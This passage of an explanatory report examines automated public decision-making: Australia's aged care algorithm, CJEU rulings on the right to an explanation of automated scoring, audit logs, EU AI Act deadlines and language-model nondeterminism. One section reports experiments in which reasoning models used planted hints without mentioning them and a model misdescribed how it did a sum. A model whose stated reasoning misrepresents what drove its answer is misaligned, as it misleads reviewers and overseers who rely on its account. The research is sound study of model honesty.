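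Open Forum also points out that each of the 11 tests has an error rate, and argues that the errors compound when the tool combines them. That can happen, but independent errors also partly cancel out, so a combined score may be more reliable than a single test. The bigger worry is that a small error can change the result for people near a cut-off. Mr Novak missed Level 4 by 0.1, and one more mistake on a memory test would have put him in it.

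The government and its critics also disagree about testing. According to the Aged Care Guide, officials conceded at Senate estimates hearings that the algorithm had never been trialled before its rollout. They also conceded that there had been no consultation on its final version, Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. The department replies that it tested the questions on 22,000 people in 2023 and used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to revise the algorithm.

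In an investigation published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman pointed out that those trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the report found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2 of the Robodebt Royal Commission, on explaining and monitoring automation. The investigation did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or how often they were wrong, and after a year in use the tool still had no public estimate of its error rate.

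Parliament has acted faster than the department. The Senate passed a private member's bill from Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokesperson, that would make the tool support professional judgment instead of replacing it. The bill would also require notices to explain how an assessor had used the tool, and would let people assessed since November 2025 ask for a reassessment (HelloCare, 2026). The lower house had not passed it by July. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in late November a Senate committee called for immediate changes to the law so that assessors could override the algorithm.

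The government expects to open a narrower review route, for exceptional circumstances, in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

### Disability funding and automated judgment

The Administrative Review Council advised in 2004 that expert systems should not automate the exercise of discretion. The aged care system arguably complies, because the Rules leave officials no discretion over the level. The government removed that discretion from the law before it automated the decision.

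The Australian government plans a different approach for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities. The law would still call for judgment, but the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS For Future Generations) Bill 2026 would allow computer systems to exercise it by making an "evaluative determination". According to the bill's explanatory memorandum, as iTnews reported in July, the term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment and forming a state of mind.

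Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, found this particularly worrying where people's most basic rights are at stake. He thought the bill needed much better safeguards against incorrect or unlawful decisions and would make automated decisions harder to review. Chaney had already reported in March that external review would not help much. A person could appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, but it could only tell the agency to reassess the person and run the tool again. Tribunals that review the merits of a decision can normally replace it with their own.

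The bill was still a proposal when Santow criticised it. By September, Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026), a summary of press coverage, described changes to the scheme that would make people rely on automated processes for some entitlements. This suggests at least part of the reform was going ahead, but does not show whether the provision on evaluative determinations had become law.

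### Who the law treats as the decider

In aged care, the delegate is legally the decision-maker. Senator David Pocock asked what delegates were for if they could not override the tool. Julia Atkinson, a departmental official, said they check that the assessor has filled it in properly. She said the assessor's decision "is to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately represent the person.

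That is an odd description of a funding decision, because the official vouches for the answers and never considers whether the amount is right. Australian courts have had some trouble with this kind of arrangement. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a template, and a computer generated a letter telling Mr Pintarich that the tax office would accept a lump sum of about $839,000, including interest. He paid, and the office later asked for more interest.

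Two of the three Federal Court judges held that the letter did not record a decision to waive the rest of the interest. They reasoned that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter appeared to express a conclusion that the officer had never reached. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology, since computers can now do some or all of the deciding.

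The case concerned a letter that went further than the officer had intended, so it does not decide what happens when Parliament authorises a computer to act. It does show that, without such authorisation, a person can rely on an official letter and then discover that there is no decision to enforce or review.

Parliament's usual solution is a deeming provision, which treats the computer's output as an official's act. An early example is section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act, introduced in 2001, which lets the head of the department, the Secretary, arrange for computer programs to make any decision that officers may make under social security law. The computer's decision then counts as the Secretary's. That removes the difficulty in *Pintarich*, because the applicant has a decision to challenge and somebody is answerable for it. But the Secretary may never have heard of the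 applicant. A reviewer who wants to know why the Secretary refused a claim can only look at the computer's record.

In its March 2026 guidance for people who commission bills, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel requires that legislation expressly authorise a system to make a decision before it may do so, and that a nominated person, usually a minister or agency head, have ultimate responsibility for the decision. If the decision involves discretion or evaluation, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts, the agency should first get advice from the Attorney-General's Department. The Office warns that Senate committees will ask whether the system might fetter a discretion.

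The guidance is softer than the Council's position, because it allows an agency to automate a discretion if the agency takes advice and Parliament agrees. It is a starting point for agencies and does not state official policy. For disability funding, deeming would identify who is responsible for an evaluative determination, but that person would not have evaluated anything. The garnishee orders in New South Wales were unlawful because no official had been "satisfied" of anything, whereas under the disability bill the law could accept that a computer had been satisfied.

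### Disclosure and the proposed laws

People can ask for a review of an automated decision only if they know about it, and agencies have been poor at telling them. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner found 64 federal statutes that permit automated decisions and 23 agencies that could make such decisions. In October 2025 it searched those agencies' websites for the information that freedom of information law requires them to publish. Four agencies disclosed that they used automation to make decisions but did not clearly explain how. Nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on it.

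The OAIC found no evidence that 17 of the 23 agencies with permission to automate were doing so. It identified two agencies that probably used automation without disclosing it. Press coverage of Chaney's bill misreported the OAIC's work as a finding that at least 23 agencies were using automation.

The Freedom of Information Act also protects people from being disadvantaged by an unpublished rule if knowing about it would have let them lawfully avoid the disadvantage. This would do little for Mr Novak, since knowing the weight given to falls would not have prevented him from falling.

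Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 on 7 September. It would create one mandatory framework for federal agencies, with a public register of automated systems, notice to the people affected, human override for high-risk decisions and a right to a fast review. Her March paper also proposed that agencies publish each system's weights and the results of tests they ran before using it, with limited exceptions for commercial secrets and for systems that people could otherwise game.

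The paper covers systems whether or not they count as artificial intelligence. This matters because the government's existing AI policy, which requires impact assessments and accountable officials, does not cover the aged care tool, according to Chaney. A fitted formula can therefore be too simple to fall under the rules for AI, while its equations are also left out of the legal instrument that contains the rest of the tool.

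The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own framework. It began consulting in November 2024, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises 41 submissions and a survey. Of the 20 survey respondents, 18 thought it very important that they could ask for a review, and 17 thought it very important that a human could fix an error. Twenty people are too few to represent the public, but submissions from lawyers and advocacy groups also called for humans to be able to replace incorrect decisions. In July 2026 the government chose the Attorney-General to lead the framework, and in September a spokesperson said the department was still consulting.

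The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that Patricia Sparrow, head of the advocacy group Council on the Ageing, objected to agencies automating important decisions now while "promising to work out the rules tomorrow".

### What a reviewer needs

To give Mr Novak Level 5, a reviewer needs the legal power to replace the level the tool produced. A new assessment can correct the record of his falls but not the formula. The government fears that overrides would bring back the old differences between assessors, and they probably would to some extent. The department could limit this by having a small group of trained reviewers decide these cases, requiring written reasons, and publishing how often each reviewer changes a level.

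Letting reviewers change the result may also raise costs. Idaho's reviewers raised most of the care budgets they reconsidered, and Australia's department has pointed out that aged care funding is limited. Parliament can reasonably cap the total or set aside part of it for reviews. But a cap is a poor reason to stop a reviewer from correcting someone's level of care when the description of their condition is accurate and the resulting level is wrong.

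The reviewer also has to see the grounds for the result. For the first two layers, these are the answers and the provisions of the Rules that the tool applied. For the third, the reviewer needs the equations, because "Level 3" alone does not show that Mr Novak was 0.1 short. The equations would still not explain why a fall counts for 0.8. To judge that, the reviewer would need to know how well the formula predicts the needs of people with similar answers, which the department has not shown. The assessor's free-text notes belong in the file too, since the operation appears nowhere else.

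The power and the file are not much use without a standard for judging the result. If the Rules define the right level as the one the algorithm produces, then Level 3 is correct whenever Mr Novak's answers are correct, even if every clinician who meets him disagrees. According to Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the government's remedy for aged care applies only to results that are "clearly incorrect". That test has the same gap unless the law specifies what a correct result is. The Ombudsman recommended letting delegates substitute a decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Clinicians will sometimes disagree about how these tests apply, but the tests let a reviewer consider the person as well as the form.

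A test of "exceptional circumstances" would leave out people whom the formula underfunds because of a common need. If the formula undervalued incontinence, for example, thousands of people would get too little, but their cases would not be exceptional. Reviewers could expose such a fault if they were allowed to correct ordinary cases and the department looked for patterns in their reasons. The department would then have to change the formula for everyone. Centrelink failed to make that kind of change when tribunal members kept rejecting debts based on averaged income.

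## Reasons and audit trails for a score: the Austrian credit case

Australia's aged care department did not release its equations for most of the tool's first year, whereas European law gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. In a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, set out what that right covers.

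### The refused phone contract

According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how the assessment worked. The company went to court, arguing that anything beyond what it had already told her was a trade secret.

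She had received only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had counted equally towards it. The score showed very good credit standing, yet she had been refused because she was assessed as unable to afford €10 a month.

Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. The company gave her nothing more, and the Vienna city authorities, who were supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that it had already done enough. CK then took the city to court. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum she needed:

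- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received on each factor
- the ranges within which different data earn the same value

The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether it had given her the real formula. With all this information, she could have recomputed her score, as K.C. could recompute her Idaho care budget, and found out if the company's explanation was false. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this information EU law required the company to disclose.

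### What the CJEU required

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the CJEU read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The company must explain which of CK's data it used and how, in a way she can understand, even if the calculation is complicated.

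Sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how far a change in her data would have changed the result. The company also has to explain why the score it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

The words "actually applied" are probably the most valuable part of the judgment, since they rule out a plausible general description of credit scoring that does not match what the company did. But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. Although CK has a separate right to check that her personal data are correct, the court did not say that she must be able to recompute her score. She could therefore receive a clear explanation and be unable to find out if it was wrong. A readable summary helps most people, but a lawyer or statistician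 acting for them would also want the formula. The judgment doesn't prevent a company from supplying both.

The CJEU was firmer on trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information must show it to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law rules out a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. In Houston, by contrast, the school district itself never saw the vendor's code. A European judge could have inspected it, though the teachers might still have received only part of it.

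The ruling did not end CK's case, because the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to apply it. By then, more than five years had passed since she won in Austria.

### Why a credit case matters for public agencies

The right to this information depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, lists three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and lays down suitable safeguards. Public agencies mostly need such a law.

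The word "solely" left an obvious loophole. A scoring company could say that it only calculated a number and the bank made the decision. The bank could say that its decision was not automated, or that it did not know how the number was calculated. The CJEU addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ credit because of a SCHUFA score. In a passage quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the court noted that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains, companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be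 provided to data subjects* points out that SCHUFA left open how much the person could find out, which is the question CK's case answered.

Neither judgment depends on the defendant being a private company. The GDPR covers public authorities that process personal data, and Articles 15 and 22 contain no general exception for them. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds that a ruling of this kind also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. A welfare agency that refuses claims on the basis of a score must therefore give claimants the kind of explanation CK was owed, unless legislation validly restricts the right.

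The SCHUFA ruling may help people whose cases an official nominally decides. If a caseworker refuses nearly everyone whom the software scores below a cut-off, a claimant could argue that the score was the real decision. The argument is less certain when a single agency both produces the score and makes the decision, because the court was worried about a gap in protection when one company does the scoring and another decides. The claimant's position is much the same, though.

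The protection has weak points for public decisions. Article 22 sets out the rights to human intervention and to contest the result for decisions based on a contract or consent, but leaves the safeguards for decisions under a statute to that statute. The GDPR's preamble says these safeguards should always include an explanation and human intervention. Legislatures may also restrict access to information for certain public purposes if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it.

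All of this applies to rule engines too. Colorado's notice that read only "Eligibility Denied" would fail the test in CK, even though the software behind it used only hand-written rules.

### Three explanations of Mrs Doyle's score

A company or agency that wants to satisfy the CJEU has to choose what kind of explanation to give. The fitted formula from Mrs Doyle's claim for a heating supplement is small enough to show how much depends on the choice:

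score = 6.0 + 0.1 × (years over 67) − 0.6 × (earnings in hundreds of dollars) − 0.9 × (1 if records show another adult at the address, otherwise 0)

The agency refuses anyone who scores below zero, which corresponds to a probability below 0.5. Mrs Doyle scored −0.12, partly because her grandson has some of his post sent to her house.

If the agency sent Mrs Doyle the exact weights, she might conclude that a second adult matters more than earnings because 0.9 is larger than 0.6. But the earnings weight is 0.6 only because the formula counts earnings in hundreds of dollars. If it counted in single dollars, the weight would be 0.006 and every score would stay the same. Weights also depend on which other traits the formula includes. If people who share an address tend to earn more, the computer can shift some of the weight from one trait to the other with little loss of accuracy, so −0.9 is not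 a reliable measure of how much officials cared about a second adult.

Attribution divides the result among the inputs. For a formula that adds up weighted inputs, each input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and a comparison value. The difficulty is choosing the comparison. The table compares the person with the average past applicant and with a 70-year-old who got the supplement.

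| Input | Mrs Doyle | Average applicant | Effect on score | Successful 70-year-old | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years over 67 | 3 | 5 | −0.20 | 3 | 0 |
| Earnings | $920 | $700 | −1.32 | $880 | −0.24 |
| Another adult at address | 1 | 0.2 | −0.72 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Total | | | −2.24 | | −1.14 |

Both calculations are correct, but the first makes earnings the main reason for the refusal and the second makes it the grandson's post. An agency that wanted to avoid discussing its address records could choose the first without lying.

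Attribution gets harder when inputs interact. Suppose a more complicated model takes off 2 points only if a person both earns over $900 and shares an address. Shapley values, a popular method from game theory, average each input's effect over the possible orders of adding the inputs, so they attribute 1 point of the loss to each. Mrs Doyle would reasonably infer that correcting her address would win back 1 point, but it would win back both.

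The CJEU suggested explaining a decision by describing what would have changed the result. The agency could write, "If you had earned $900 or less, we would have paid you." That is true, because earnings of $900 bring her score to exactly zero. It is also badly misleading, because it reads like a legal limit and the formula contains no such limit. Without the grandson's post, she could have earned up to $1,050 and still received the money. The agency could also truthfully tell her that she would have been paid if she had been a little over a year older, but that would be of no use to her. A fair letter would list every change that would have been enough on its own, including the one to her address record, because that is the one she can dispute.

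Even a perfect explanation of Mrs Doyle's score would show only that the agency had decided her claim on the wrong basis. That would help her lawyer, but it would not justify the refusal.

### What a log can record about a language model

Explanations of this kind help much less with a language model, which has billions of weights, so most proposals focus on recording what happened around the model.

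Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a chronological record that shows any tampering. It covers the choice of model, the data used to adapt it, tests, deployment and later changes. It also records who approved each step and any requirement they waived, because technical logs usually omit this and the approvals end up in scattered emails. The researchers have built an open-source software library that creates such records.

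They illustrate the need with two invented cases. In one, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators have to find out which version was live, which instructions and settings it had, and who authorised any emergency changes. In the other, a hospital's note-writing assistant may have left out follow-up appointments, and investigators also want to know how often doctors accepted its drafts with hardly any edits. An agency could use the same figure to see whether officials were reading the drafts they were given.

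In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that organisations should also be able to log the evidence a system left out. Many language models work with a search tool that picks documents from a long file, and an official who sees only a summary of those documents may not know that others exist. Niu compares this with Tang dynasty China, where eunuchs who began as messengers gained the power to decide which reports reached the emperor first. The emperor still made the final decision, but he based it on papers the eunuchs had chosen.

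Suppose such a tool prepares Mrs Doyle's file. A good log might read:

| Event | Record |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Draft a decision under sections 12 to 14", version 7 |
| Documents found | Payroll report, claim form, telephone note, payslip |
| Documents passed to the model | The first three |
| Documents left out | Payslip, ranked fourth when the limit was three |
| Model | Exact version and settings |
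| Draft | Refusal, because earnings were $920 |
| Official's edits | Corrected the spelling of her street |
| Approval | Name of official, 40 seconds after opening the draft |

A reviewer can see within a minute that the model never received the payslip, which would have brought her earnings under the limit. A log that listed only the documents the model received would have made the refusal look sound. The record still doesn't show why the search tool ranked the payslip last, or why the model did not raise special circumstances under section 14.

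Niu also offers some statistical evidence that administrative systems hide their failures. Across countries from 2016 to 2024, greater state capacity and digitisation were associated with fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of AI. But capable governments may simply have fewer failures. The case for logging omissions doesn't depend on this evidence, because a missing document can change a decision.

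*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026), by an independent researcher who works from fraud detection systems, distinguishes replaying a decision from judging it. A complete log may be enough to replay a decision, but judging it also requires evidence that the right data were available, that the model suited the task, and that the system called in a person when it should have. In one example, a fraudulent payment scores 0.72 against a threshold of 0.75, so it goes through without review. The score and threshold explain why it went through, but investigators still have to find out whether the score or the threshold was wrong.

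Solozobov checked four designs against six groups of information that a decision record should contain, such as the context, the logic and any human override. Rule engines supplied five of the six because of how they are built, and learned models that score a case supplied far fewer. Systems of AI agents, which divide a task and pass parts of it to other models and outside services, fully supplied none. These ratings come from analysing the designs, not records at real agencies. Actual records can be worse than a design allows, as in Colorado, where the rule engine could have produced a good record but kept almost nothing. Solozobov also concedes that a record of human approval cannot by itself show whether the person thought about the case. The 40 seconds in Mrs Doyle's log are therefore only a reason to ask the official whether they did.

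### Does the stated reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but experiments give agencies good reason not to file this text as the missing explanation.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave two models multiple-choice questions, once plainly and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. When the hint suggested that someone had obtained the answer improperly, the figures were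 41 and 19 per cent respectively. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail are poor signs of honesty.

A benefit file contains many possible hints. A caseworker might have written "I don't believe her" on a telephone note, and the model might draft a refusal that discusses only the payroll figures. The experiment suggests that the note's omission from the reasoning would be weak evidence that it had no influence.

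Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) found the problem without planting hints, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether one thing was larger or older than another, for example, and then asked the reverse. Some models answered yes to both and gave a fluent argument each time. The researchers found such patterns in 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini and 7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also one of the models that did badly with the hints, so how faithful a model looks depends heavily on the test.

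METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, partially defended written reasoning in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It made the hints complicated enough that a model had to work something out before using them, and the working then nearly always appeared in the text. Written reasoning may thus be fairly reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. This is only moderately reassuring for an agency, because a prejudice triggered by a name or an address takes no working out, and a more capable model may be able to use a complicated hint without writing anything down.

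Asking the model for its reasons afterwards is no better. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), also from Anthropic, traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the size of the answer and another worked out the last digit. The model answered correctly, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which it had not used.

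These models were all from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for newer ones. The problem doesn't depend on the exact rate, because a reviewer reading one draft cannot tell whether its reasoning is faithful.

An agency can still treat the reasoning as a proposed justification and check it against the file and the Act. To find out what influenced the draft, it would do better to remove the caseworker's remark and rerun the file enough times to account for ordinary variation between runs.

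### When the EU's logging and explanation duties start

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate logging and explanation duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed only some of these duties.

| Provision | Duty | Start date |
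|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Users of the system must keep its logs for at least six months and tell people that it is involved in decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | Users of the system must explain its role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 |

The dates come from Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended text. The amendment postpones the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include the logging duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* places the right to an explanation in a later chapter, so the general start date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment did not change that date.

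People can already ask for an explanation, but agencies need not yet keep the logs that would help them give one. An agency might argue that it owes no explanation before December 2027, because the article that classifies systems as high-risk was also postponed. The better reading is probably that the list of high-risk uses already identifies these systems, since the legislature could have postponed the right to an explanation in Article 86 and did not, but a court may have to settle the question.

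According to the preamble on EUR-Lex, legislators delayed the requirements because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. It adds that a product lawfully on the market before the new date can stay there without meeting the new requirements, provided its design does not change significantly. The Act as first adopted already gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030. For logs, the amendment comes close to a general pause, although National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations not to treat it as one.

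Even once they apply, the logging duties are fairly limited. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs are meant to help identify risks and monitor the system's performance. The Act specifies minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, which must record when someone used them, which database they searched, which input matched, and who verified the result. It has nothing as specific for benefit scores, and it does not mention documents that a search tool left out. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires users to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Six months is short for welfare decisions, since Robodebt asked people about earnings from years before. The duty also covers only logs under the user's control, which could be a problem if a vendor runs the model on its own computers.

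Article 86 is more promising. It covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, so an agency cannot avoid it by having an official sign off on the result. It requires an explanation of both the decision and the system's role in it. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, which leaves fully automated decisions mostly to the GDPR. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisations' association, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The CJEU reasoned in much the same way in CK's case, and it would be odd if the newer right gave people less.

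The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to generate its output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt would almost certainly have fallen outside that definition. Europeans who face a faulty rule engine have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

### The case that AI can make agencies easier to scrutinise

The American legal scholar Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that the existing system of records and reasons has become hard to understand. Governments hired experts for technical problems, and courts and legislators struggled to follow their work, so the law came to require more records and longer explanations. When the Environmental Protection Agency revised its limit for fine particles in the air, it took three years to change one number, handled 700,000 comments, and published a 200-page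 introduction that was supposed to be concise.

Caputo thinks AI could help the people overseeing the agency by processing that complexity for them. A court or a campaign group could use it to translate technical material, find the assumptions behind a conclusion, and search a huge record cheaply. Judges now mostly ask whether an agency's reasoning is plausible. With better tools, they could test more of the evidence behind it.

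This advantage holds even if the model's account of its reasoning is inaccurate. If a language model's output cites a payslip on page 212 that contradicts the refusal, Mrs Doyle's lawyer can check that page. Finding what a model missed is harder, and a tool that summarises the record for a judge can leave things out, as the agency's tool did.

Human explanations also set a low standard. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the one on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the researchers suggested it. This is close to what happened in the hint experiments. Officials who refuse claims presumably do the same thing sometimes. An agency can run a language model a thousand times with one fact changed, which it can't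 do with an official. But an official is responsible for deciding the claim properly, and a tribunal can question them about it under oath.

Caputo proposes three legal changes for agencies that use AI:

- Each agency would keep a dossier on every system it uses in a decision, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- An update that changes a model enough to amend the rule it applies would require a fresh public procedure.
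- Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard of accuracy, fairness and quality, and no longer simply to their expertise.

The material-change rule would cover updates, which most older guidance overlooks. Idaho's budgets fell sharply after officials refitted the formula, and the rule would have made them explain the new numbers before anyone lost care. Caputo thinks agencies could build all this with existing technology, although each use would need its own testing and safeguards. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact, so a test that covers many decisions at once is appealing.

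Deference to audits is the riskiest of the three, because an audit of a whole system can miss an error in the one decision a claimant is challenging. Dun & Bradstreet's model might easily have passed an audit of its accuracy. But the company sent CK a good score while the phone operator acted on a bad one, and nobody noticed until a court examined her file.

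## Asking a language model the same question twice: experiments on reproducibility

CK's two credit scores contradicted each other, and a language model can similarly give contradictory answers. It may refuse a claim on Monday and grant it on Tuesday, even though the file, the instruction and the model have not changed.

Suppose a reviewer wants to check the refusal of Mrs Doyle's heating supplement two years later. The reviewer could reasonably expect three things:

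- If the agency runs the same file again, the result stays the same.
- If someone describes the same facts in different words, the result stays the same.
- The agency can still run the version of the system that refused her.

A rule engine normally provides all three, so the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office had little reason to separate them in its guide. The engine applies fixed rules to facts in fixed fields, and an agency can store old rules for decades, as the office asks. But wording can still affect the result, because an officer has to read the telephone note about Mrs Doyle's grandson and enter "yes" or "no" for living alone. The officer might have entered a different answer if the note had been worded differently. A language model takes the note itself as input, so the agency can at least test how much the wording matters.

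### Why identical runs can differ

The most obvious cause is sampling, the partly random choice of each next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The model gives every possible token a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Suppose a draft has reached "The supplement is", and the only serious candidates are "not", with a score of 2.0, and "payable", with 1.6. At a temperature of 1, "not" has a 60 per cent chance and "payable" 40 per cent. At 0.5 the chances are 69 and 31 per cent. At zero the software always takes the token with the higher score, so Mrs Doyle should get the same refusal every time.

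In practice, answers can still vary at temperature zero because computers round numbers. The scores come from adding up a vast number of small products, and a chip keeps only a limited number of digits at each step. Imagine a chip that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because the chip rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 both times.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because it rounds 1,008 up.

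If "not" and "payable" have almost equal scores, a difference like this can change which score is higher. The rest of the letter then continues from a different word.

The order of addition can change because a server saves time by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and the chip divides up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies this as the main reason hosted models vary at temperature zero. The company showed that the same batch gives the same result each time, whereas many engineers had blamed the variation on parallel parts of the chip finishing in an unpredictable order. Mrs Doyle's result could therefore depend on how busy the vendor's computers were when her file arrived. An agency that rents a model cannot see the other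 requests in its batch.

Agencies can also fix the "seed", the number that starts the random choices, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this removes only the variation from sampling. The number and type of chips can also change the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is strongest in models that reason at length before answering, because a tiny difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

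### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

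Both birthplaces are correct, so the model gave fewer than 80 different answers across the 80 texts. An agency can tolerate variation in a letter's phrasing, but it has a problem if the result changes or if one letter relies on a fact that another leaves out.

The company then rewrote the relevant operations so that the additions for each request happen in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix slows processing, however. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version. The improved version therefore took about 60 per cent longer than the ordinary software, which an agency could probably accept for benefit decisions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a later method that enforces identical results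 only for the requests that need them, so a vendor need not slow down everyone else's.

Fitted formulas and ordinary classifiers seldom need any of this. Idaho's spreadsheet gave K.C. the same budget to the cent every time, because it calculated a short, fixed sum without sampling. One exception was Nissewaard's fraud program, which gave different results from the same input. Hosting can also introduce small variations. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five hosted "decision models", which return a choice and a probability instead of writing text, by sending each one 50 items twice. Four made identical choices both times and the fifth matched on 96 per cent, although most of the probabilities shifted slightly. The failure therefore comes mainly from how vendors run language models, and a government with enough buying power could require them to fix it.

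### Legal questions asked 20 times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether a model's conclusion, as well as its wording, changes when a question is repeated. They took 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. They had a language model condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then asked three leading models of 2024 which party should win, repeating each question 20 times at temperature zero.

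| Model | Questions on which the answer changed at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% |

These figures count every question on which even one of 20 answers differed, so they are much higher than the chance that a single rerun would reverse a decision. On a question that a model answered 19 times one way and once the other, two randomly chosen runs would disagree only 10 per cent of the time. The researchers also picked cases that divided experienced judges, whereas most benefit claims are easier.

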